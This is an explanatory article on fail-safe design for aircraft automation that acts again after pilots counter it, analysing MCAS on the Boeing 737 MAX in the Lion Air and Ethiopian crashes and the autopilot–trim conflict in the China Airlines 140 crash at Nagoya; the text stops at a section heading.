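# Fail-safe design for automation that acts again after operators counteract it

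## What happens when automation acts again after an operator has countered it?

Aircraft, cars, trains and industrial plants have automatic functions that keep the machine out of dangerous conditions by moving a control when a sensor reading passes a limit. Some of these functions keep acting, or act again, after the operator has countered them. This is useful when the danger is real and the operator has misjudged it, but it has also killed people. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) on the Boeing 737 MAX repeatedly moved the nose down in response to false sensor data before two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, in which 346 people died.

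Suppose a pilot is flying an airliner by hand, and the aircraft has a function that lowers the nose when the wing meets the air at too steep an angle. The sensor that measures this angle sticks at a high value, so the function lowers the nose. The pilot sees the aircraft descending from level flight and raises the nose again. The sensor still shows the high value, so the function lowers the nose a second time. Neither action changes the stuck reading, so the cycle can keep repeating.

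With a working sensor, the same logic stops on its own. If the angle really is too steep, lowering the nose reduces it until the reading falls below the limit.

### Elevator, stabilizer and angle of attack

An aircraft pitches when its nose rises or falls. satcom.guru's *stabilizer trim* (2018), an engineering blog post, names the horizontal stabilizer and the elevator as the two fundamental pitch controls. The stabilizer is the small wing at the tail, and the elevator is the movable strip along its rear edge. Pulling or pushing the control column moves the elevator. On most airliners, the whole stabilizer can also tilt slowly. The tail usually presses downwards to balance the aircraft. According to a second post on the blog, *movable stabilizer* (2019), tilting the stabilizer to a more downward angle increases this force and raises the nose, while a more upward angle reduces it and lowers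 the nose.

Pilots use the elevator for quick pitch changes and the stabilizer for lasting ones. Holding the elevator off its neutral position takes a steady force on the column, which soon tires the arms, so the pilot trims the aircraft by moving the stabilizer until the force disappears. The trim switch is commonly by the pilot's thumb, according to the engineering consultancy Exponent, and it runs an electric motor. In some aircraft a computer may also adjust the trim, and in others the autopilot flies using the trim motor. Boeing's *737 Flight Crew Operations Manual* (2008) describes a single electric trim motor for the stabilizer, so on that aircraft the pilot's electric trim commands and the automatic ones go to the same motor.

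A badly set stabilizer can overpower the elevator, and a little algebra shows why. To a first approximation the force on the tail is proportional to

a₁i + a₂δ

where i is the angle of the stabilizer, δ the deflection of the elevator, and a₁ and a₂ the force that each produces per degree. Tilting the stabilizer turns the whole surface, while the elevator turns only the rear part of it, so a₁ is larger than a₂. To cancel a stabilizer error of Δi the pilot needs an elevator deflection of (a₁/a₂)Δi in the other direction. If the ratio were 2, a round figure for illustration, three degrees of stabilizer would cost six degrees of elevator, and an error greater than half the elevator's travel would leave the pilot with nothing more to pull. Speed makes matters worse. The air presses harder on a deflected elevator as the aircraft accelerates, and the hydraulic actuators that move it have a maximum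 force, so at high speed the elevator may not reach its full deflection at all.

The angle between the wing and the oncoming air is the angle of attack. When it grows too large, the airflow separates from the wing, lift drops sharply and the aircraft stalls. A typical angle-of-attack sensor is a small vane on the side of the fuselage that lines up with the airflow. Ice, a bird or a maintenance error can make its reading wrong but plausible. A computer can detect some of these errors by comparing the readings from two vanes. The 737 MAX had two, but MCAS relied on only one, as the Congressional Research Service's *Cockpit Automation, Flight Systems Complexity, and Aircraft Certification* (2019) noted.

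### Four kinds of automation that move the controls

An autopilot flies the aircraft towards targets the pilot has chosen, such as a heading or an altitude. *AC 25.1329-1C* (2014), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance on autopilots and related systems, defines the autopilot function as automatic control of the airplane, typically in pitch, roll and yaw. The pilot turns the autopilot on and can see that it is on.

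Stability augmentation adds control movements that change how the aircraft responds, often while the pilot is flying by hand, but it does not steer the aircraft toward a set target. Boeing's manual describes one such function, the Mach trim system. Above Mach 0.615, it shifts the elevators relative to the stabilizer as speed increases, which gives the aircraft speed stability at high Mach numbers. MCAS also worked in manual flight and was more like these functions than like the autopilot.

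Envelope protection restricts what the pilot's own commands can do. Fly-by-wire control makes this possible. The Congressional Research Service explains that it sends the pilot's inputs to computers instead of through direct mechanical linkages. The software can then block a command that would put the aircraft in an unsafe state. Manufacturers disagree about how strict the limits should be. The crew of an Airbus A320 cannot exceed them while the normal control laws are active, whereas a Boeing 777 pilot can exceed them by using extra force.

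A stick pusher, an older and simpler device, pushes the control column forward when the angle of attack reaches a preset value and stops when the angle has fallen far enough. Manufacturers fit it to aircraft that handle badly in a stall or may not recover from one. On some types the pilot can overpower it, and some types have a switch to disable it.

These differences affect what a pilot understands about the system opposing their inputs. A pilot fighting an autopilot knows that it is the autopilot, or can find out from the display. Augmentation and protection functions are normally on from the start of the flight without anyone engaging them, and a pilot who first encounters one during a malfunction may be unable to identify what is happening.

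### Three ways in which automation and operator can collide

A simple state model covers all four kinds. A function is armed when it is on and monitoring its trigger but commanding nothing. It becomes active when the trigger condition holds and it moves a control. It is opposed when the operator acts against that movement. Reset is the event after which the logic treats its last action as finished and may act again, and it returns the function to the armed state:

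armed → active → opposed → reset → armed

If the trigger is still present when the function resets, the function passes straight through the armed state and becomes active again. A designer can prevent this with a re-arming condition (a further requirement on the vehicle, the sensors or the operator's actions) or a latch that holds the function off until someone deliberately releases it. Without either, the operator's own correction may reset the function, in which case each attempt to undo the action allows the automation to act again.

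In repeated discrete action, the function repeats this whole loop. Each action may be small and strictly limited, but the movements can add up. If each action moves the control by a and the operator takes back c before the next, the control has moved by n(a − c) after n rounds. With a = 2 units and c = 1.5, eight rounds leave the control 4 units out of place, twice as far as any single action could move it. An operator who fully reverses each action keeps the total at zero, but has to keep doing so for as long as the trigger lasts, which leaves less attention for finding the fault.

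In a sustained opposing action, the function stays active without resetting while the operator opposes it. One example is a stick pusher that holds the column forward on a false reading. Another is runaway trim, a malfunction in which, according to Exponent, the stabilizer or another trim device fails to stop. Whether the operator can overcome the function depends on strength, speed and endurance. Because the action is continuous, it is easier to notice than one that pauses for several seconds and seems to have ended.

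Hidden opposition is harder to see because it involves a second control. Suppose the autopilot is holding altitude and the pilot leans on the column, but not hard enough to disengage it. The autopilot responds to the resulting error by moving the stabilizer the other way. The two efforts cancel, so the aircraft hardly departs from its path while the stabilizer moves further and further from where it should be. In the model's terms, the autopilot is opposed at the elevator but active and unopposed at the trim. The consequences appear when either the pilot or the autopilot stops opposing the other. *Autopilot Stab Trim Authority*, an opinion piece on a personal website, describes an abrupt pitch-up when an autopilot disconnects with the stabilizer set far nose-up. It adds that pilots naturally respond to the falling speed by applying power, which raises the nose further on aircraft with engines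 under the wings.

The FAA has known about this problem since at least 1999, when a Federal Register notice included pilot and autopilot interactions that create hazardous out-of-trim conditions in a list of autopilot problems. Current FAA guidance on autopilots gives the remedy as an example: automatic trim should not oppose the crew's override in a way that would cause unacceptable motion when the autopilot disengages. The guidance also notes that the override force may be small, slow and sustained. A pilot may apply it by accident, or on purpose to "assist" the autopilot, and so may oppose the autopilot without realizing it.

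### Override, disengagement, inhibition and reset

In ordinary speech, "overriding" and "turning it off" can refer to several different operator actions. An override, as the FAA's guidance also uses the term, opposes or alters what a function is doing without first switching it off, while disengagement switches it off. With inhibition, the function stays on, but its logic blocks one of its outputs while some condition holds. For example, when a pilot trims by hand with the autopilot engaged, the FAA accepts a design that either disengages the autopilot without a large jolt or inhibits the pitch trim change. A reset, unlike the other three, is an event in the function's logic, and an operator can cause one without meaning to.

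The 737 generations before the MAX had all three operator remedies for unwanted trim. The pilot could override the trim by grabbing the spinning trim wheel and holding it, which according to satcom.guru would stop any runaway, barring problems in the jackscrew that drives the stabilizer. The pilot could also inhibit the electric trim by moving the column against its direction, which stopped the trim, according to a short technical description of the aircraft, *stabilizer description* (2018). Cutout switches on the control stand disengaged the electric trim or the autopilot's use of it. The same cockpit also used the word "override" in a different sense. A further switch had a position marked OVERRIDE that defeated the column's inhibition, so that a crew with a jammed elevator could still pitch the aircraft with trim.

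What happens next depends on how the operator countered the automation. After an override, the function is still engaged and its trigger may still be present, so it can act again. An inhibition stops the function only while the blocking condition lasts, so a pilot who relaxes pressure on the control column may allow the automatic trim to resume. Only disengagement takes the function out of operation, but it also removes any protection the function was providing.

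### Severity classes

Aviation regulators grade a failure by the harm it would do and then limit how often it may happen. The current US figures are in the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), and the underlying rule is *System Safety Assessments* (2024).

| Class | Effect | Allowed likelihood | Average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin; slightly more work for the crew | Probable | Order of 10⁻³ or less |
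| Major | Significant loss of margin or increase in workload; possible injuries | Remote | Order of 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | Large loss of margin; workload too high for accurate or complete work; serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew | Extremely remote | Order of 10⁻⁷ or less |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | Order of 10⁻⁹ or less |

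Failures with no effect on safety have no limit, and the figure for minor failures is for reference only. The average per flight hour is the number of times engineers expect the failure condition to occur over the lives of all aircraft of the type, divided by the total hours those aircraft will fly. For a type that flies 100 million hours, the limits are about 1,000 major events, 10 hazardous ones and a one-in-ten chance of a single catastrophic one. The FAA also requires that no single failure be catastrophic, however improbable it is.

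Automation that acts repeatedly is hard to place in this table. One unwanted push that the pilot easily corrects might be minor. The autopilot guidance lists effects that earlier certification programmes put in the higher classes: a deviation that may injure passengers was major, a stall was hazardous even if the crew recovered, and an unrecoverable loss of flight path control was catastrophic. A series of identical pushes could pass through all of these. The analyst therefore needs to classify the series rather than a single push, which is consistent with the FAA's guidance that applicants consider the sequence of system responses and crew actions that follows a failure.

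### Who is mistaken?

A function should not always give way when the operator resists, because the operator may be wrong. With a healthy sensor, the aircraft may really be close to a stall when the function pushes the nose down and a startled pilot pulls back. Several accidents in the 2000s involved crews who responded wrongly to a stick pusher. The function may be unable to distinguish a real stall risk from a sensor fault, because both can produce a high angle-of-attack reading and a pilot pulling against the push.

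Probability theory puts the difficulty exactly. Let W stand for the function being wrong, R for its being right, and O for opposition from the operator. Then

P(W | O) / P(R | O) = [P(W) / P(R)] × [P(O | W) / P(O | R)]

The pilot's resistance affects the odds only through the last factor. If pilots nearly always resist a false push and hardly ever resist a correct one, this factor is large, and resistance is good evidence of a fault. If a surprised pilot tends to pull in both situations, the factor is close to one, and resistance barely changes the odds.

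An operator's opposition does not by itself show whether the operator or the automation is wrong. Automation that always yielded would give no protection in the emergencies it exists for, but if it always acted again, a stuck sensor would keep it and the operator countering each other endlessly. Having the function shut itself off after a fault, the fail-passive approach, does not solve this problem because something must first detect the fault.

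## Why did MCAS keep moving the nose down on the 737 MAX?

The original MCAS could not detect a false angle-of-attack reading. It also treated each use of the pilots' trim switches as the end of one event, after which it could activate again. With a bad sensor, each correction the pilots made therefore allowed MCAS to move the nose down again.

### What MCAS was for

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and Boeing mounted them higher and further forward. At a high angle of attack, the engine housings produce lift ahead of the aircraft's centre of gravity, which pushes the nose up. The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) identifies these engines as the source of the instability that led to MCAS.

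A pilot would feel the effect through the control column. Normally a tighter manoeuvre takes a harder pull, and the growing force serves as a warning. Without MCAS, the force on the MAX would not have grown near the stall in the way certification rules require. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the Indonesian transport safety committee's final report on the first crash, reprints one such rule, which requires column force to keep rising with load factor even when the aircraft is out of trim.

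MCAS supplied the missing force by moving the stabilizer. If the stabilizer trims nose-down while the pilot is holding the nose up, the pilot has to pull harder on the column to keep the same attitude. KNKT describes the purpose as improving the gradient of column force and reducing the tendency to pitch up. MCAS was thus a handling aid for flight conditions that airline pilots seldom encounter, but it used the most powerful pitch control on the aircraft.

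### The original logic

The sequence below combines the descriptions by KNKT and the FAA (2020), the latter from the agency's review of the redesigned aircraft.

1. The aircraft had two flight control computers, each reading the angle-of-attack vane on its own side. Only one of them, the master, ran MCAS on a given flight. The left computer was master when the aircraft powered up, and the role then alternated from flight to flight.
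2. MCAS was armed whenever the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up. It became active when the master's angle-of-attack reading passed a threshold that varied with Mach number.
3. It then trimmed the nose down by up to 2.5 degrees of stabilizer movement, at 0.27 degrees per second. The size of the command depended on the angle of attack and the Mach number.
4. If the reading fell below a lower threshold, MCAS returned the stabilizer to its original position and reset.
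5. If a pilot pressed the electric trim switch on the control wheel, the pilot's command stopped or reversed the movement. Five seconds after the pilot released the switch, MCAS reset. If the reading was still high, it issued a new nose-down command.

With a sensor stuck at a high value, step 4 never happened, so MCAS moved the nose down without ever reversing the movement. The pilots had to reverse it themselves, and the switch they naturally used to do so led to step 5. MCAS then re-armed after five seconds, with no other condition.

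The FAA notes that any press of the trim switch, however brief, reset MCAS. Pilots who never touched the switch would have faced only one command, because nothing else would have reset MCAS while the angle-of-attack reading stayed high. They would still have had to hold a badly trimmed aircraft by force.

Each new command also moved the stabilizer another step in the same direction, without aiming for a particular position or checking how far the stabilizer had already moved. According to KNKT, the design assumed that crews would use the switches to bring the aircraft all the way back to neutral trim. If they did, each step would start from the same place and be harmless, but the logic did not check that they had.

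Pulling the control column back stopped nose-down trim on earlier 737s, but it did not stop MCAS on the MAX. MCAS could not have worked if pulling back stopped it, because a pilot nearing a high angle of attack is normally pulling. Boeing therefore modified the switching module for the first officer's column so that pulling back no longer interrupted the trim while MCAS was active. Pulling back interrupted the trim again as soon as MCAS stopped, so a pilot who tested the column a moment later would have found it working normally.

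### How the error grows

The cockpit scale for stabilizer trim runs from 0 to about 17 units, and one unit is one degree. Zero is fully nose-down, and at 4 units the stabilizer is level with the fuselage. A full command took

2.5 ÷ 0.27 ≈ 9.3 seconds

The flight recorder from the second crash shows a movement that matches one such command almost exactly. The stabilizer went from 4.6 units to 2.1 in nine seconds, according to *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), the final report of Ethiopia's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau.

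Let p be the number of degrees that the pilot restores in each cycle. If MCAS completes every command, the formula for repeated action gives an error after n cycles of

n(2.5 − p)

Restoring the full 2.5 degrees took longer than losing them because the pilot's trim was slower than MCAS's. KNKT explains that electric trim on the 737 has a high rate with the flaps out and a low rate with the flaps up, and that MCAS commanded a high rate. In one cycle on the Lion Air recorder, eight seconds of pilot trim at the low rate raised the stabilizer from 4.67 to 6.27 units, or 0.2 units per second. At this rate p = 0.2t, where t is the number of seconds the pilot holds the switch, and reversing a full command takes 12.5 seconds.

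| Pilot's trim input in each cycle | Degrees restored (p) | Error added per cycle | Error after three cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 0.4 | 2.1 | 6.3 |
| 5 seconds | 1.0 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 10 seconds | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 12.5 seconds | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |

Pilots usually trim in short bursts, checking the feel of the column after each one. This habit was dangerous with MCAS because a two-second burst moved the stabilizer back only 0.4 degrees and allowed MCAS to move it another 2.5 degrees nose-down. If the stabilizer started at 5 units and the pilot answered each full MCAS command immediately with a two-second burst, the stabilizer would have reached its nose-down stop in a little over half a minute.

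Interrupting the command early was a much better tactic. If the pilot pressed the switch s seconds after MCAS started, the stabilizer had moved only 0.27s degrees, and the time needed to restore it was

t = (0.27 ÷ 0.2)s ≈ 1.35s

The pilot then needed five to six seconds of trim to counter four seconds of MCAS. Countering every activation this way could keep the aircraft under control indefinitely.

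The formulas leave out that MCAS commanded less movement at high Mach numbers and that the stabilizer cannot travel past its stops. Neither limit would have saved an aircraft at low altitude. According to the FAA, several commands together could produce a mistrim that the crew could not counter with the elevator alone.

### The flight before Lion Air 610

On 28 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX flew from Denpasar to Jakarta as flight 043, with a newly installed left angle-of-attack sensor. A repair shop had miscalibrated the sensor, and it read about 21 degrees higher than the right one throughout the flight. Just after take-off the captain's stick shaker, a motor that vibrates the column to warn of a stall, started and ran for the remaining 96 minutes of the flight.

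The false angle of attack also corrupted the airspeed and altitude readings, because the aircraft's computers use angle of attack to correct both. As a result, the captain's and first officer's displays showed different values. The AOA DISAGREE alert, which would have pointed to the cause, did not appear. Boeing's display software had mistakenly tied the alert to an optional angle-of-attack gauge, which only about a fifth of airlines had bought. Lion Air was not one of them.

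The captain compared the displays, concluded that his was wrong and gave control to the first officer. When the crew raised the flaps, the nose began to drop. A third pilot, in the cockpit's spare seat, warned that the aircraft was diving, and the first officer complained that the control column was too heavy to hold. After the stabilizer moved automatically for the third time, the captain decided to treat the problem as a runaway stabilizer, a malfunction with its own 737 checklist, and set the stabilizer trim cutout switches to CUTOUT. On the MAX this cut power to the trim motor, so neither MCAS nor the pilots' electric trim could drive it.

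A few minutes later he tried the switches in their normal position again. Nose-down trimming resumed almost at once, so he cut the power a second time. The crew trimmed with the hand wheel for the rest of the flight and landed in Jakarta. KNKT calls the decision to continue to Jakarta highly unusual. The captain reasoned that none of his three checklists included an instruction to land at the nearest suitable airport.

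His entry in the maintenance log mentioned the airspeed and altitude disagreements and a warning light, but left out the stick shaker, the runaway stabilizer and the cutout switches. The switches were back in their normal position after landing. An engineer cleaned the air-pressure lines that feed the airspeed and altitude instruments, tested the system and released the aircraft. KNKT listed this gap in the log as a contributing factor, according to the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, an accident database.

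Flight 043 proves that a crew could survive the fault without knowing what MCAS was. It is weaker evidence that any crew should have survived it, because Flight 043 had a third person in the cockpit and its captain knew before departure that engineers had just replaced the sensor.

### Lion Air 610

The same aircraft left Jakarta the next morning with 189 people on board. KNKT found no sign on the cockpit voice recorder that the pilots had discussed the previous day's fault. The stick shaker started as the aircraft lifted off, and the airspeed and altitude alerts followed.

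Two minutes later the flaps reached the up position and MCAS acted for about ten seconds, moving the stabilizer from 6.1 units to 3.8. The captain called for the flaps to be extended again and trimmed the nose up. Extending the flaps disarmed MCAS, though probably neither pilot knew it. The recorder shows further automatic nose-down trims while the flaps were out, most lasting a second or two, but given KNKT's description of the logic, MCAS cannot have caused them. After about two minutes the flaps moved back up, with no discussion of it on the voice recorder. MCAS acted again as soon as they were fully up.

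From then until the end of the recording, about six and a half minutes, MCAS issued at least 26 nose-down commands, roughly one every 15 seconds, and the crew made at least 34 nose-up inputs. The captain was flying for the first 21 commands and came close to fully offsetting them. He usually interrupted MCAS within a few seconds and then trimmed nose-up for at least as long, and most of the time he got the stabilizer back above 5 units.

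The durations that KNKT lists for this stretch add up to roughly 95 seconds of MCAS trim and about two minutes of pilot trim. At the rates above, MCAS and the pilots each moved the stabilizer about 25 degrees in total, or about 1.5 times its full range. The aircraft drifted above and below 5,000 feet but stayed under control.

While the captain was doing this, the first officer was looking for the Airspeed Unreliable checklist, which the captain had asked for soon after take-off. Finding it took more than three minutes. One of its steps requires the aircraft to be in trim and in stable flight, which MCAS kept preventing. Air traffic control, which had heard only of a "flight control problem", issued eight heading changes. The crew never declared an emergency. The stabilizer kept moving until the end of the recording, which shows that they never used the cutout switches.

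About a minute before the crash, the captain handed control to the first officer. The stabilizer was then at 5.4 units, a reasonable setting. The first officer trimmed in short bursts.

| Seconds before the recording ended | Length of MCAS command | First officer's trim in reply | Recorded stabilizer position (units) | Pull on column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54 | 8 seconds | 1 second | 3.4, then 3.5 | not listed |
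| 39 | 3 seconds | 1 second, then 4 seconds | 2.9, then 3.4 | 65 lb |
| 27 | 8 seconds | 2 seconds | 1.3 | 82 lb |
| 11 | 4 seconds | 2 seconds | 0.3 | 93 lb |
| 1 | to the end | none | near zero | up to 103 lb |

In these cycles MCAS trimmed the nose down for 23 seconds, and the first officer trimmed it up for 10. He twice exclaimed that the aircraft was flying down. The captain, who was on the radio arranging separation from other traffic, told him it was all right.

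KNKT infers that the captain's training or experience had taught him to hold the trim in, and that the first officer's had not. The first officer's training records do mention difficulty handling the aircraft. But neither man knew that MCAS existed, because Boeing's manuals and training for the MAX did not mention it. The captain had still found a way to cope with it. He did not explain this method when he handed over control, and nothing in the voice recording suggests that he thought of it as a method.

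### Ethiopian Airlines 302

Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered airlines to adopt a revised runaway stabilizer procedure that covered repeated nose-down trim from a false sensor reading. Pilots received written instructions from Boeing but no formal training, according to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*. According to Ethiopian Airlines' records, the airline complied with the order in November 2018 by amending the flight manual.

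On 10 March 2019, flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa with 157 people on board. Moments after lift-off, the left angle-of-attack reading jumped to 74.5 degrees while the right stayed near 15, and the stick shaker started. After two failed attempts, the captain engaged the autopilot, which flew the aircraft for 32 seconds before disconnecting. Four seconds later the flaps were up, and MCAS became active. EAIB records four activations.

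The first MCAS activation ran its full nine seconds and moved the stabilizer from 4.6 to 2.1 units. The captain pulled back with about 90 pounds of force, then trimmed nose-up for two seconds, which raised the stabilizer only to 2.3 units. The second activation began five seconds after he released the trim switch. This time he interrupted it and trimmed nose-up for nine seconds, returning the stabilizer to 2.3 units and stopping when the ground-proximity warnings ceased.

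The first officer then suggested the cutout switches twice, and the captain agreed. They had reached the correct remedy within about 38 seconds of the first MCAS activation. MCAS issued a third command on schedule, but the stabilizer did not move because the power was off.

Cutting the power also left the stabilizer stuck 2.3 units more nose-down than before MCAS had acted. At 0.2 units per second, the captain would have needed to hold the trim switch for another 11 or 12 seconds to get it back. For the next two and a half minutes, the crew held the nose up by pulling with an average force of 94 pounds. The nose rose when both pilots pulled and sank when only one did.

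Meanwhile, the engines had stayed at about 94 per cent of their rated fan speed since take-off, and the airspeed passed the 340-knot limit and settled between 360 and 375 knots on the first officer's side. The false angle of attack contributed to this by making the two airspeed calculations disagree, so the flight management computer stopped sending valid commands to the automatic throttle, with no explicit alert. The higher speed increased the force needed to move the controls. The first officer tried to trim by hand and reported that it was not working, most likely because the air loads on the stabilizer kept the trim wheel from turning.

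After two and a half minutes with the power off, the crew returned the cutout switches to normal. The recorder shows two short nose-up inputs on the electric trim, which left the stabilizer at 2.3 units. About five seconds after the second input, MCAS acted for the fourth time and moved the stabilizer to 1.0.

That 1.3-degree movement was only about half a full command, but the aircraft was now very fast and had no spare elevator authority. The pitch angle fell from slightly nose-up to almost 8 degrees nose-down in three and a half seconds. The pilots' pull on the column after this was not enough to recover the aircraft. EAIB gives the greatest force as 110 pounds in its summary and 180 pounds in its account of the flight. The recording stopped 23 seconds after the activation began, with the nose more than 40 degrees down and the airspeed at 500 knots.

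Restoring the power was the only way to get fast trim back, and it could have worked. MCAS could not move the stabilizer while a pilot held the trim switch, so a long, unbroken input might have brought the aircraft back into trim. Instead, the pilots made two brief inputs, which only started the five-second delay before MCAS could act again.

### The dispute over the crew's part

AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* reproduces EAIB's finding that the probable cause was repetitive, uncommanded nose-down inputs from MCAS, which was acting on false sensor data. AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (2023) interprets this finding as blaming Boeing alone. AirInsight, an aviation news site, quotes passages from the report in which EAIB says that the two pilots could not physically manage the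 forces and that repeated MCAS activation made the aircraft uncontrollable.

The US National Transportation Safety Board, which had taken part in the investigation, objected. The Ethiopian report left out the board's written comments, so the NTSB (2022) took the unusual step of publishing them itself. Aviation Week quotes its central claim that "appropriate crew management of the event" under existing procedures would have allowed a recovery. The board asked for two additions to the probable cause. According to the flight-tracking service Flightradar24, one was the airline's failure to prepare its crews for uncommanded stabilizer movement.

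The French investigation bureau, BEA, which had read the flight recorders at Ethiopia's request, responded to the final report in *Safety Investigation into the Accident to the Boeing 737 Registered ET-AVJ* (2023). Its comments also focus on the crew's actions, according to Flightradar24. BEA thinks a fuller analysis of those actions would yield safety lessons beyond MCAS.

The NTSB and EAIB also disagree about the facts. The NTSB says the sensor failed because an impact, most likely with a bird, tore off its vane, and that EAIB left out the evidence for this. EAIB lists electrical and flight-control faults in the months before the crash and argues that a bird could not explain them. EAIB also criticizes the lack of MCAS documentation for pilots. The NTSB calls this criticism misleading because Boeing had told every MAX operator about MCAS four months before the crash.

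The recorded data support part of each account. The NTSB is right that the aircraft was recoverable for a time, since the crew could have trimmed for longer before cutting power to the trim motor and could have reduced thrust. But the crew also found the right switches in well under a minute, despite a stick shaker, contradictory airspeeds and ground warnings, and then lost the aircraft because of the stabilizer's position when they used them. EAIB's "uncontrollable" describes the last half-minute much better than the first. The NTSB's additions concern why the crew did not recover, and do not dispute the finding that MCAS created the situation they had to recover from.

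### What Boeing knew about repeated activation

The House committee's majority staff investigated the history of the design for 18 months, using an estimated 600,000 pages of records and two dozen official interviews. Democratic staff wrote the report alone, so its characterizations warrant some caution, though the documents it cites warrant less.

Repeated MCAS activation came up within the 737 MAX programme before any airline flew the aircraft. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure discusses it in connection with a "squawk", the aviation term for a written defect report. The committee also found that MCAS did not meet Boeing's own design requirements for the function.

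Other findings help explain why the problem went uncorrected. The chief project engineer for the MAX approved MCAS without fully understanding it. Boeing rejected an indicator light for it, and references to MCAS were removed from the material for pilots. Boeing and the FAA have suggested that the certification complied with the regulations. The committee takes this as evidence that the regulations are flawed, since a compliant aircraft model had crashed twice in under five months.

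The FAA later listed repeated commands and unlimited total movement as separate safety issues and required Boeing to correct both before the aircraft could return to service.

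## In what other ways has aircraft automation worked against its pilots?

MCAS acted on a false reading, but automation can also work against pilots when its sensors are accurate. On a China Airlines Airbus in 1994 and a Loganair Saab in 2014, the autopilot kept following a target that the pilots no longer wanted. The pilots overpowered the autopilot at the control column, but it kept trimming the other way, a form of hidden opposition. The Airbus crashed, and the Saab came within about 1,100 feet of the sea.

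### China Airlines 140

On 26 April 1994, an Airbus A300-600R from Taipei was approaching Nagoya with 271 people on board. The first officer was flying by hand. At 20:14:05 local time, he accidentally triggered the go-around lever, which sets the automatic systems to abandon the landing and climb. Japan's Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission partly blamed the lever's position (*Aircraft Accident Investigation Report*, 1996). The lever sat just below the knob of the thrust levers, and pilots triggered it by moving their fingers in the same direction as when they gripped the knob or reduced thrust.

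Thrust increased, and the aircraft levelled off above its glide path. The captain told the first officer to "disengage it", probably meaning go-around mode, and to get back down to the glide path. Thirteen seconds after the lever moved, one of the pilots engaged both autopilots. Neither mentioned it on the voice recording, and the commission could not determine who did it. They may have hoped the autopilots would capture the glide path. But the flight director, the display that guides the pilot's steering, was still in go-around mode, so the autopilots entered that mode too.

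The crew could not leave go-around mode just by pressing the button for landing mode. They first had to select a different mode for both the vertical and the sideways guidance, and the commission infers that they tried only the landing button. The captain remarked twice in the next half-minute that the aircraft was still in go-around mode, but he kept telling the first officer to push.

On this aircraft, pushing hard enough on the control column mechanically disconnected the autopilot's actuator from the elevator until the pilot let go. The stabilizer had no such disconnect, so while the first officer pushed the nose down to land, the autopilot kept trimming the stabilizer nose-up to climb back to the programmed path.

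| Local time | Altitude | Stabilizer, nose-up | Elevator, nose-down | Event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20:14:05 | 1,070 ft | 5.3° | 0° to 1° | First officer triggers the go-around lever |
| 20:14:18 | 1,040 ft | 5.3° | 3.5° | One of the pilots engages both autopilots |
| About 20:14:36 | 880 ft | 12.3° | 8.5° | Stabilizer stops close to its nose-up limit |
| 20:14:49 | 700 ft | 12.3° | not listed | First officer disengages the autopilots |
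| 20:14:57 | 570 ft | 12.3° | 9.9° | Stall protection adds thrust |
| 20:15:11 | 600 ft | 12.3° | near its limit | Captain applies go-around thrust |
| 20:15:31 | 1,730 ft | 7.4° | not listed | Aircraft reaches its highest point, already stalled |

The stabilizer moved seven degrees in about 18 seconds. The whole tail surface has about three times the area of the elevators, so cancelling this movement would have taken more than seven extra degrees of elevator, and the first officer had added only five. At first he made up the difference by reducing thrust, and the aircraft began to descend towards the glide path, which hid the problem. Then the nose began to rise even though he was still pushing.

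The voice recorder picked up three clicks of a pitch trim switch while the autopilots were on, but the switches had no effect because engaging an autopilot inhibited them. The first officer disengaged both autopilots after 31 seconds. This stopped the automation but left the stabilizer where it was, and two seconds later he told the captain that he still could not push the nose down.

### How stall protection made it worse

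The A300's alpha floor protection automatically added thrust when the angle of attack became too large. With the flaps set for landing, its threshold was 11.5 degrees. The mistrimmed aircraft passed this angle eight seconds after the autopilots disengaged. More thrust normally helps an aircraft escape a stall, but here it also pushed the nose up, and the stabilizer was already near its nose-up limit.

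The captain took over at 20:15:03. He pushed the column fully forward and reduced thrust, apparently still hoping to land. When the nose kept rising, he decided to go around and restored the thrust, which raised the nose further. He pressed the trim switch only in short clicks, which moved the stabilizer back 1.4 degrees in about eight seconds. The commission takes the short clicks as a sign that he did not know how far out of trim the aircraft was. Another automatic function, designed to trim the nose down at a high angle of attack, probably caused much of the stabilizer's later movement.

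The nose rose to more than 52 degrees above the horizon, the airspeed fell below 75 knots, and the aircraft stalled. It crashed next to the runway 100 seconds after the first officer had triggered the lever. The accident killed 264 people and seriously injured the other seven.

Every part of the automation seems to have worked as its designers intended. The Japanese commission ran a computer simulation using the recorded flight data, and the simulated stabilizer movements matched the real ones. The alpha floor responded to an angle of attack that really was too high. Better sensors or cross-checks between them would not have helped, because the autopilot was not receiving false data.

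### What the crew could see at Nagoya

The mode display showed GO AROUND throughout, and the captain read it. The trim wheels had white stripes and turned with the stabilizer, and two indicators showed the stabilizer's position. But the wheels and indicators were on the centre pedestal, outside the pilots' normal view, and the cockpit was dark.

An earlier version of the A300-600 design had a warning sound, the "whooler", for continuous stabilizer movement in both manual and automatic flight. It sounded excessively in the last moments of automatic landings, so the UK Civil Aviation Authority asked Airbus to reduce this. Airbus responded by disabling the sound whenever an autopilot was in command. The commission thinks that a continuous warning would have made the crew suspect that something was wrong.

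The first officer could also feel that the column was unusually heavy. He reported this late, perhaps because he was busy following the captain's instructions and knew he had caused the problem. The captain was not holding the column, so he could not feel the force.

Even a pilot who knew that the autopilot was on might have thought it safe to keep pushing the column. The A300 allowed pilots to use the column to help the autopilot capture a glide path, and the captain had flown Boeing 747s, where he may have learned to expect an autopilot to yield. The flight manual described overriding the autopilot as a safeguard against malfunction and warned against doing it during normal operation, but did not explain how to tell which situation applied.

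### The missing modification

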